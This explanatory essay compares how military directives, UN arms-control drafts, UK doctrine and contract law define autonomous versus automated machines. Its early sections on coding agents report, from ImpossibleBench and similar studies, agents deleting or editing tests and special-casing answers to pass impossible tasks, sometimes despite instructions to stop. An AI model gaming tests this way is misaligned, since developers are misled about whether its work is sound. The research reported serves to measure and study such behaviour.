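# How policy documents distinguish goal-directed machines from task-executing ones

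## Goals, tasks and the machines in question

Laws, military directives and technical standards on robots and artificial intelligence often treat a machine that carries out a set task differently from one that pursues a goal. A goal-pursuing machine may respond to events its makers never planned for, so lawmakers and military planners tend to want to supervise it more closely, and sometimes to ban it. Few of these documents explain how to tell the two apart.

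The glossary in the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), written for British members of parliament, shows the usual wording. It defines an automated system as one that performs specific tasks "within human-set parameters". An autonomous system, in a definition taken from a Ministry of Defence laboratory, uses AI "to determine its own course of action". The glossary adds that writers sometimes use such terms interchangeably and that autonomy has no agreed definition. These two definitions would give an inspector little help in classifying a real machine, since most machines of any complexity both run within limits that people set and select among actions.

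A task is a specified piece of work with an end point. A goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, by different routes if circumstances change. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around reaching a goal.

### Three machines

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room's temperature falls below a setting and off when it rises above that setting. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes this as a maintenance goal, a range of acceptable temperatures, and contrasts it with an achievement goal such as the destination of a self-driving car, which the car discards on arrival. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer and the room warms up again. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat because it has no other way to reach its goal.

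A program that sorts invoices by fixed steps might read the supplier's name from a set place on the page, move the file into the folder of that name, and stop when the inbox is empty. If a supplier redesigns its invoices and prints the name in another corner, the program misfiles them and does not correct the error later. If a language model read the name instead, the program would handle odd layouts better, but its structure would stay the same. *Building effective agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic, uses "workflow" for systems of this type, in which language models and tools follow code paths that a programmer set in advance. It uses "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use.

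The third machine is a coding agent. A developer gives it a program that fails some of its tests, which are short checks that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. The developer tells the agent to make the failing tests pass but doesn't list the steps. The agent reads files, edits them, runs the tests, and tries something else if they still fail.

A coding agent can pass tests in ways its developer would never have approved. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug. The paper measures such behaviour using two existing collections of programming problems, with the tests altered so that no program can satisfy both them and the written specification. Any pass therefore means that the agent took a shortcut, such as editing the tests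 or writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks, drawn from multi-file software projects, but only 2.9% of a comparable set of self-contained puzzles. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer models on impossible puzzles and recorded passes on 21.7% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

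### Why the line is hard to draw

The wording of an assignment is little help in deciding whether a machine, such as the invoice sorter or the coding agent, has a task or a goal. "Sort these invoices" can be reworded as "bring about a state in which every invoice lies in the right folder" without any change to the program. Similarly, "keep the house at 20 degrees until Sunday" describes a thermostat's goal as a task with a stated content and an end.

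Technical definitions also fail to separate goals from tasks. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) defines a goal state as a condition of the world that an agent should reach. A problem consists of a starting state, some goal states and some failure states to avoid. A task is a problem that someone has assigned to an agent, so every task includes a goal. In the paper's example, a vehicle must pass a certain position before a deadline with some energy left, and it can do so through many different uses of the accelerator. The paper also rejects the contrast between achieving a state and maintaining one. Any goal state has to last for some time, if only long enough for somebody to detect it, so arriving at a destination and holding a temperature differ only in how long the state must last.

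However they are described, the machines behave differently when something changes. The sorter repeats its steps even if they no longer lead to the right folder, whereas the coding agent usually tries another repair when one fails. The thermostat falls somewhere between them because it can cope with an open window but not with a broken boiler. It therefore makes more sense to speak of degrees of goal-directedness than of two classes of machine.

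Even so, it can be unclear which goal a machine's behaviour serves. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a mouse walking through a maze towards some cheese. The mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want to eat now or claim the cheese for later. An observer can swap the piece for another and see what the mouse does, but any result still fits several more specific descriptions of the goal. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that formal measures of it only show how well a chosen model fits the system.

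Experiments can sometimes separate two particular goals, even though the general claim may well be right. "The tests pass" and "the program meets its specification" predict nearly the same behaviour from a coding agent as long as the tests are sound. *ImpossibleBench* makes the tests unsound on purpose, so the two descriptions then predict different behaviour. Which of them fits a coding agent plainly matters to a regulator, though the choice between "any cheese" and "this cheese" may never matter.

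Describing machines in terms of autonomy does not avoid these difficulties. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, written for people who must show that robots are safe, defines autonomy as the capability to make decisions free from human control. It acknowledges that all software "implements decisions in a sense", because every program takes one branch or another, and suggests that a kettle that switches itself off when the water boils is automatic, not autonomous. It prefers to use "autonomy" where the environment is open, the range of options is very large and the machine faces considerable uncertainty. A coding agent working on a large project meets all of these conditions, while the invoice sorter meets hardly any. But the conditions indicate a hard problem, which a machine could face without being organised around any goal.

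The defence analyst Scharre (2015) observes in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* that people tend to call an old mechanical thermostat "automatic", a programmable one "automated" and a self-learning one "autonomous", with no clear boundaries between the labels. All three have the same goal of keeping a room at a comfortable temperature, and the labels reflect how complex the mechanism is.

### How a language-model agent works

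A language model takes text and produces a likely continuation. It keeps no memory between uses, so the software around it must resend the whole conversation each time. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison describes a coding agent as a model, a system prompt of standing instructions, and tools, running in a loop. A tool is a function that the software can execute when the model calls it, such as opening a file or running a command.

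*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carries out a request. The software first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. Each item has a role that determines its priority: system first, then developer, then user, then the model's own earlier messages. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. To fix failing tests, for example, the model might first request to run them, then to open the file named in the error message, and then to change a line. A single assignment can involve hundreds of such requests. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

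The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool request. Anthropic notes that developers often also set a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

Willison (2025) reports a popular definition by the engineer Chip Huyen, in which agents plan an approach and run tools in a loop "until a goal is achieved". Huyen connects this with a textbook account in which anything that perceives its environment and acts on it is an agent, with the thermostat as the classic case. Tools that only read correspond to the thermostat's sensor, and tools that change something correspond to its switch. The analogy is helpful, but it doesn't cover how the loop stops. A thermostat physically compares the temperature with the setting, whereas the basic loop in Codex does not compare the state of the program with what the user wanted. The loop stops when the model's output has a certain form, whether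 or not the tests pass, so if the agent has a goal, it must be somewhere other than in the loop.

### Four places where the goal might sit

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a Georgetown University brief for policymakers, distinguishes what a designer wants a system to do, the simplified objective the designer writes down, and what the system then does. Suppose a designer wants a robot to move a mug without breaking anything. The written objective might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for slowness, and its behaviour may match neither the designer's intention nor that objective. With a language-model agent, one company may train the model, another may build a product on it, and a customer then gives it tasks, so "the agent's goal" could mean any of four things.

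The *training objective* is the score that developers adjust a model to improve. For much of training, this score measures how well the model predicts the next word, which Rudner and Toner describe as a powerful but far from perfect proxy for giving sensible answers. Later stages may reward other things, such as code that passes its tests. The training objective explains how a model came to behave as it does, but the finished model need not pursue that objective, and a deployed coding agent can run without computing a reward.

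The *developer's instructions* are standing text included with every prompt, such as an order to leave the test files alone. The *user's request* is the assignment itself. Both exist only as text that the model receives again at each step, and both usually leave out part of what their writers want. For example, someone who types "make the failing tests pass" almost certainly wants a working program but hasn't asked for one.

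Finally, a goal can be the *outcome that the behaviour tends towards*, whatever anyone wrote. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a goal can exist without being stated explicitly, so observers have to infer it from behaviour. For example, mathematics as a field has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although the field never set itself that goal.

These four can diverge. AI researchers call one common form of divergence specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner's examples include a boat in a racing game that earned more points by circling in a harbour than by finishing the race. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between a coding agent's score on the tests it works against and its score on a further set of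 tests. At the 90th percentile, the gap widened by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

For some models, the outcome depends heavily on the instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried four wordings on impossible puzzles with contradictory tests. In the loosest, they asked for a function that met the specification and passed all the tests, and in the strictest, they told the model to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. GPT-5 took shortcuts in 92% of cases under the loosest wording and 1% under the strictest. A pass under the loosest wording is hard to call disobedience, since the researchers had asked for one. But OpenAI's o3 still took shortcuts in 33% of cases under the strictest wording, despite the instruction to stop. In a separate trial on the multi-file tasks, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% once the model could flag the problem for a human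 and quit. An agent firmly set on passing the tests would have had no reason to take that option, so the result is evidence against GPT-5 having a strong goal of that kind. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

If a document refers to "the system's goal" without further detail, the phrase could therefore mean any of four things for a coding agent. The EU's definition of an AI system, which refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", allows more than one of these meanings.

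### What a definition does in a policy document

A legal definition has to be more precise than a dictionary's because its most basic function is to establish which machines a rule covers. New York City had trouble with this after its council set up a task force on the city's "automated decision systems" in 2017. According to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2022), one city agency objected that the task force's definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, the group had narrowed its goal to defining the systems that should be subject to oversight.

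A definition can also cover too little. Schuett (2021) argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that existing definitions of AI fail the main requirements for legal definitions. He notes that a law covering only systems that achieve their goals would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians. This is a serious defect because such a car most needs regulating.

Once a machine is in scope, a definition may determine which duties apply to it. A law could require the owner of an invoice sorter only to record that it exists, but require the operator of a coding agent to provide testing and human review, so the classification could make a large difference to costs. Definitions also determine what a prohibition covers. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot operate with "meaningful human control". The Parliamentary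 Office of Science and Technology reports the campaign's count that 83 states support a binding instrument and 12 do not. A ban needs an especially precise definition because each state has an interest in reading it in a way that excludes its own weapons.

Buyers may also use a definition to set out what a supplier must deliver and what they may refuse. Scharre holds that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without naming the function, because a car that drives itself still leaves the choice of destination to a person. An army that orders "an autonomous vehicle" has therefore not specified which functions the vehicle must perform on its own.

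### Stand-in criteria

Officials, courts and buyers need properties that they can check, and goal-directedness is difficult to check even in a laboratory. Most documents therefore replace a direct test for goal-directedness with a stand-in criterion, a property that is easy to check. Voting laws similarly use age as a stand-in for mature judgement. Schuett recommends a similar approach for AI law in general, in which laws drop the term "AI" and instead define the main sources of risk, such as a technical approach, an application or a capability like physical interaction with the environment.

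The oldest stand-in for goal-directedness is the absence of a human, and definitions of autonomous weapons commonly depend on whether the machine can act without further intervention by an operator. In other documents, the criterion is whether the machine is free to choose how to reach a goal that someone else has set. A stricter criterion is whether it can change its own goal, an ability some writers reserve for the highest grade of autonomy. EU law refers to a system's objective, the purpose its provider declares for it, and how narrow its task is. Official guidance on AI agents from 2025 and 2026 tends to use planning and action over several steps as the criterion.

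## Acting without human intervention

Rules based on the absence of human intervention classify a machine by whether a person has to act after it is switched on and before it does something consequential, such as firing a weapon or accepting an offer. The machine's purpose and complexity don't affect the classification. This is the usual test, but some states have used or proposed stricter ones for weapons. Britain's required an understanding of "higher-level intent", and China proposed its criteria in 2018.

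Defining autonomy as acting without human intervention suits military lawyers because the laws of war place duties on people and states, not on machines. If a strike kills civilians, investigators need to find who decided on it, which is harder if no person chose the target.

### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. This version of the directive, issued in January 2023, replaced one from November 2012 whose definition ended with "a human operator". Removing "human" did not change the meaning, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

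An *operator-supervised* weapon, which the 2012 version called "human-supervised", gives its operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still counts as autonomous because it can fire without the operator doing anything.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. A specific target group means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, while "any tank of this model" is too general.

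The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. That makes them fairly easy to apply, but they overlap because the autonomous class depends on what a weapon can do and the semi-autonomous class on what somebody intends it to do. A drone that can pick its own targets, but whose users always intend to pick them for it, fits both classes.

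The classification matters because most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if their makers don't intend them to work autonomously in any mode, so the directive uses intention here to decide cases where the categories overlap. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles by striking objects such as incoming missiles, as are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service points out that, contrary to many news reports, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons.

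The directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or any system that is not a weapon system. Some of these exclusions apply to devices that few people would consider autonomous. The exclusions for mines and cyberspace capabilities matter more, because both can act long after the last human decision.

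### The Red Cross definition and the UN text

In a 2021 position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". In the ICRC's account, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen. This account explains better than the American wording why the absence of human intervention is a concern.

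States have negotiated a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's chair kept a draft known as the rolling text. A version from July 2024, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), was close to the American definition and described a weapon that can "select and engage a target" after activation.

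By December 2025 the wording had changed. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". It must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" and do so "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks".

The last phrase requires the human to be absent only during the *execution* of identifying, selecting and engaging. People design every weapon, load it with a description of its targets and launch it, but none of this counts as intervention in those tasks. The phrase also does not fit the usual contrast between tasks and autonomy. The British parliamentary glossary classes a machine that performs specific tasks within limits set by people as automated, whereas the UN text classes a weapon that performs three such tasks as autonomous.

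A subparagraph confirms that a weapon still qualifies as autonomous if "a human operator sets the parameters of the target(s)". For example, an officer might send a drone to attack any armoured vehicle it finds in a certain valley before noon. The officer has set the target type, place and time, but the drone identifies the armoured vehicles and selects which to hit. If setting parameters counted as intervention, hardly any weapon would be autonomous, because every weapon works from some description that a person supplied. A government could then exempt almost any weapon from the rules by pointing to that description.

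UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further rolling text dated 5 June 2026 and a draft report dated 7 July, in which the definition became paragraph 25. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called this paragraph "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

By the group's last session, which began on 31 August, the subparagraph on target parameters also included a sentence excluding weapons for which people themselves had determined a specific target or group of targets. An automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have picked out every member. It feared that "a specific group of targets" could let a machine choose individuals from within a broad category.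 Ireland objected to the exclusion because the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, so the target may no longer be what the operator thought it was. Brazil proposed tying the human choice to the moment and circumstances of the attack.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept "specific group of targets" and addressed the worry by interpreting the phrase. According to a United Nations transcript, he stated shortly before the final negotiations that it means a grouping determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. A class of objects from which the system chooses is not such a grouping, so a weapon that selects targets within a class is still covered. He also stated that everything in the paragraph depends on what a weapon "is capable of". The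 group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. On this reading, the weapon's purpose is irrelevant, whereas under the American directive, intention carries weight.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. They recommended that the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* endorse their text and decide what the group should do next, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the conference. Austria complained at that meeting that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute.

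The Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended on 21 November, a day late, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, blocked the mandate. The expert group instead has 2027 and 2028 to work out an international instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. For now the definition in paragraph 25 has no legal force, and the paragraph leaves room for later changes.

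### A mine, a homing missile and a loitering munition

An anti-vehicle mine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, and no human intervenes after a soldier has armed it. It is less clear that a mine "selects" anything, although a pressure plate that reacts to a lorry but not a hare does make a crude selection by weight. The directive excludes mines, so the question does not arise there. The rolling text of December 2025 does not exclude them, though it allows for exempting certain types of system later, so whether it covers mines depends on whether a pressure plate can "identify" a target.

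The ICRC sees a resemblance between autonomous weapons and anti-personnel mines. Its working paper proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition in the 1997 treaty banning such mines.

Yet a mine has almost no goal-directedness. If the convoy takes another road, the mine stays where it is.

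When a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile, the seeker, a sensor in the missile's nose, follows that aircraft. If the aircraft turns, the missile turns too. The missile behaves like a goal-directed system because it tends towards one outcome by different routes as circumstances change. But the directive classes such "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target.

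Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive still treats them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only targets the operator selected. The same missile fired into a busy strait without such procedures would presumably count as autonomous, so the classification depends more on how people use the missile than on the missile itself.

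A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears and then dives on it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) compares several. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects radar emissions and attacks their source. It is arguably autonomous under the directive, since its users choose where it searches and for what kind of target, but not which radar it attacks. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous, because operators largely piloted them until the final dive.

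The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is harder to classify. A 2021 UN report described its possible use against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Video of a strike would not settle the dispute, because a drone looks the same from the outside whether or not a person has approved its target.

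The American company Anduril's Altius drones fall where the directive's two classes overlap. An Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Just Security infers that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act alone as well as on its technical capacity. The UN text, as In den Bosch reads it, leads to a different answer, at least if the drone is kept from acting alone only by a procedure that its users could drop.

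Capability seems the better basis for an arms-control agreement. A rival state has little reason to trust an army's declared intentions, and a procedure can change during a war. A software update can also add or remove a capability, but the update at least leaves something to inspect.

### Software that assigns targets

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Secretary of Defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 definitions are still the latest public ones.

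The order prompted proposals for changing them. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande object that officials wrongly look for autonomy in the drone or missile that delivers the force, when the decision to strike is moving into software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and coordinates them through a program called Delta. A strike with a single small piloted drone typically takes three to six people, which gives both armies a strong reason to hand more of the work to software. Such programs do not yet make decisions across the whole process, from detection to attack, but Bondar and Mande expect them to.

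The directive might not cover a program that picks out a lorry from camera feeds and sends the nearest drone to destroy it. The drone by itself isn't autonomous, because it cannot select targets, and it isn't semi-autonomous, because no operator selected the lorry. The program does select targets, but a military department could argue that it isn't a weapon system, and so falls outside the directive, because it carries no weapon.

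Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, "embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one", that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. They accept that the existing wording already describes what such software does, but they object to the habit of applying it only to things that fly or explode. A definition that names software would make that habit harder to continue. They also suggest that the directive should then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which goes much further than their definition. For example, a program that schedules fuel deliveries can contribute to a kill, but having three senior officials review it would achieve little.

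The UN text covers the lorry case better because its "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components can include both the program and the drone, which together select and engage targets without a human. New Zealand's delegate told the expert group that, whatever words states finally chose, the important point was that the parts must operate together to enable identification, selection and engagement. The text still leaves open how loosely connected the parts can be. If a program recommends a target to a second program, which passes it to whichever drone is free, it could be hard to tell which parts belong to the system.

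Just Security argues for revising the directive's terms rather than overhauling them. Officials, companies and the public already use these terms, as they did in a February 2026 dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Anthropic's Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. The article's main recommendation is a clearer account of a "specific target group". In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do and the attack is unlawful, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. Ireland raised the same difficulty in Geneva, and Brazil's proposal to tie the human choice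 to the circumstances of the attack would help with both questions.

The article also recommends that the Pentagon classify "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for AI systems that plan and execute actions in several steps. So the two proposals are closer than their titles suggest. A modest revision could state that a weapon system includes any software that selects its targets, and set a time limit on an operator's selection. This would answer most of the CSIS objection without changing the basic test. The definition would be no closer to goal-directedness, and the mine and the homing missile would stay in their present classes.

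### Contracts without a human

The same criterion has a longer history in commercial law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, an "electronic agent" is a computer program or other automated means that somebody uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has almost the same definition but specifies that no individual reviews or acts at the time of the action or response. Like "in the execution of these tasks" in the UN text, this addition limits the criterion to the time when the machine is operating, so a website that handles an order automatically can meet it even if a shopkeeper programmed the site a year earlier.

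The Model Law on Automated Contracting covers computer systems that can carry out actions without a person needing to review them or intervene. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in 2024 for states to copy into their own legislation.

These laws refer to the absence of a human so that a party can't escape a contract merely because no person looked at it, whereas the weapons texts do so to restrict the machine. A very broad definition therefore does little harm in these laws. It can cover both a web shop that follows three fixed rules and a language-model agent that haggles over the price, and the owner of either is bound in much the same way. A definition that broad would be useless for deciding which weapons need a general's approval.

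A broad definition causes trouble only when a machine does something its owner didn't foresee. Under the UNCITRAL model law, the other party cannot rely on such an action if the machine's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. The official comment to the American act, from 1999, explains that the act was written for programs that work only within preset instructions. It adds that electronic agents might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and devising new instructions for themselves. It leaves the courts to adapt the definition if that happens.

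## Choosing the means to an end set by someone else

Some definitions of autonomy depend on how a machine arrives at its actions, not on whether a person is present. Under these definitions, an autonomous machine works out the means to an end that someone else has given it. This is close to the everyday idea of pursuing a goal. A taxi driver given an address has to find a route, and another if a road is blocked, whereas a driver given a list of turns only has to follow it. Defence bodies in Britain, the United States and NATO have all based definitions on this contrast, but they disagree about how much a machine must work out for itself.

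### The British wording

The British definition goes back at least to the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010), a note meant to settle the military's vocabulary for drones. In the note, an automated system responds to its sensors by following "a pre-defined set of rules", so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. A system is autonomous only if it is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It can use that understanding and what it perceives to "take appropriate action to bring about a desired state". It can also choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight, although people may still oversee it. Its overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

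In military usage, intent is the purpose behind an order. Officers state it so that their subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer fits the situation.

The Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) says that autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware" and must understand a situation as well as a human does. No aircraft in service or in development met this standard. The ministry expected companies to describe drones with very complex control rules as autonomous, but it classed such drones as merely automated as long as they followed rules and lacked human-level understanding. Since every program follows rules of some kind, only human-level understanding distinguishes an autonomous drone from an automated one.

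The ministry had a legal reason for separating "automated" from "autonomous". Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether each new weapon is lawful. According to the 2010 note, Britain had procedures for clearing automated systems but might have difficulty clearing autonomous ones, because nobody could easily or reliably predict their actions.

The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) kept both definitions and tied them to British policy on autonomous weapons. It said that Britain neither had nor intended to develop fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons might never exist. It added that commanders and politicians were unlikely to want them, because the weapons could limit their freedom to decide.

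### The American and NATO versions

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, set a less demanding standard. It required an autonomous system to "independently compose and select among different courses of action to accomplish goals", drawing on its "knowledge and understanding of the world, itself, and the situation". It classed a system governed by "prescriptive rules that permit no deviations" as automated rather than autonomous.

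The British and American definitions of an autonomous system both use the word "understanding", but the British one requires the system to understand what a commander wants, while the American one requires it to understand itself and its surroundings. The Defense Science Board listed "understanding intent" among capabilities that might become available in the long term. It also found that many military and commercial systems already had some autonomous capability, so it cannot have regarded understanding intent as a requirement for autonomy.

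The two bodies also had different purposes. The British ministry wanted to reassure the public about drones, whereas the American committee wanted the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster and had reason to show how common it already was. Its study includes "autonomy at rest", meaning software with no physical body, such as planning programs and Amazon's recommendation engine. Even so, the committee's 2016 definition was stricter than the one in its 2012 report, which counted a capability as autonomy if it made an action "automatic" (quoted in Bornstein, 2015, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*).

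Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve definitions from states and international organisations. The definition from Canada's defence department is almost identical to the Defense Science Board's. NATO defines an autonomous system as one that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters". Such a system relies on "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness" and follows "an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". By contrast, NATO defines an automated system as one that follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome.

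The phrase "desired goals" doesn't specify who desires them. *The Challenges Posed by 21st Century Warfare and Autonomous Systems*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, explains that the operator sets the objectives and parameters and the system then directs itself, for example by rerouting a drone. The word "optimal" is harder to defend, because few machines can find the best possible course of action outside textbook problems, and a drone that takes a fairly good route instead is surely no less autonomous.

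MCDC's *Policy Guidance Autonomy in Defence Systems*, from a NATO-led project of 2013 and 2014, describes autonomy as what allows systems to reach their goals in unpredictable and unstructured environments, and automatic functioning as dependent on fixed inputs and rules. NATO still lists a shared characterisation of autonomous systems among the outcomes it is working towards.

### The dispute over the British threshold

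Critics objected that Britain's definition made its promise not to develop autonomous weapons almost worthless. In *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, the campaign group Article 36 called the definition "far-fetched". The group feared that computers would make one targeting choice after another while their designers could truthfully deny that the machines understood anyone's intent. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), it added that the promise could look progressive without restricting any weapon Britain might actually build.

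A House of Lords committee on AI came to a similar view in April 2018. Army Technology, a trade publication, reported that the committee found Britain out of step with countries such as the United States, Norway and France, whose definitions focused on the level of human involvement. The committee recommended that the government convene military and AI experts to agree a new definition within eight months.

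Like Britain, France set a remote threshold. Its 2016 definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, requires a total absence of human supervision, and France said that such weapons did not yet exist. But the French threshold, unlike the British one, concerned something an inspector could look for.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a witness to the committee, told Army Technology that people in his field call a robot autonomous if it has sensors and only a computer program controls it. He thought the ministry was using a different meaning, related to free will, that required a weapon to show awareness and intention. He partly misread the definition, which requires a machine to understand a commander's intent, not to have intentions of its own. However, the ministry had encouraged this misreading by writing about self-aware aircraft.

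Ministers rejected requests from members of parliament to change the wording. In fairness to the ministers, they had accepted another limit besides the promise about autonomous weapons, since the Ministry of Defence had also promised in 2017 to keep all weapons under human control. The ministry explained little about what this meant, except that a person always sets the parameters when a weapon runs in an automatic mode. One such weapon is Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. The ministry classed it as automated, although it would presumably count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

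The ministry's legal argument was weaker because it supports a different threshold from the one the ministry chose. If a weapon is hard to clear because its actions are unpredictable, the definition should depend on unpredictability. The 2017 doctrine itself accepts that systems tend to become less predictable as their missions and surroundings grow more complex, and this can happen to a machine that understands nothing.

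In 2018, the ministry began to move away from its definition. According to Article 36, a concept note on human-machine teaming kept the old wording but presented it as suited to ethical and legal discussion. The note accepted that even simple mechanical devices might count as autonomous in a technical context, and suggested that the term was more useful for describing a relative ability to accomplish a task.

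The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) then based policy on the human's role. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which could mean real-time supervision or control through limits set beforehand. The ministry argued that constant supervision would sometimes be a mistake, since a ship under attack by hypersonic weapons may need defences that fire faster than a person can react. A weapon could therefore satisfy British policy and still be autonomous under the UN text, which counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator sets its target parameters.

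In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, campaigners welcomed the end of the old language but complained that the new phrase "could mean almost anything".

The Ministry of Defence also withdrew the 2017 doctrine, which *UK Air Power* has superseded. In April 2023, the security researcher Tom Watts pointed out to a House of Lords inquiry, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, that the newer publication still contained a promise that Britain would not develop armed autonomous aircraft. The definition that explained this promise was no longer in force. Under the American directive's definition, the promise would rule out far more. Watts asked the government to clarify it, partly because Britain had ordered Switchblade 300 loitering munitions. Operators approve each strike by these weapons, but officials at the manufacturer have claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous mission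 "pretty much exists today".

### A waypoint drone, a route planner and a chess program

A waypoint drone flies to a series of coordinates that its operator has entered. Its autopilot corrects for wind, so its movements vary slightly from day to day, but the drone does not choose the points or their order. It is automated under all three definitions, and the Ministry of Defence named route following as an automated function in 2011.

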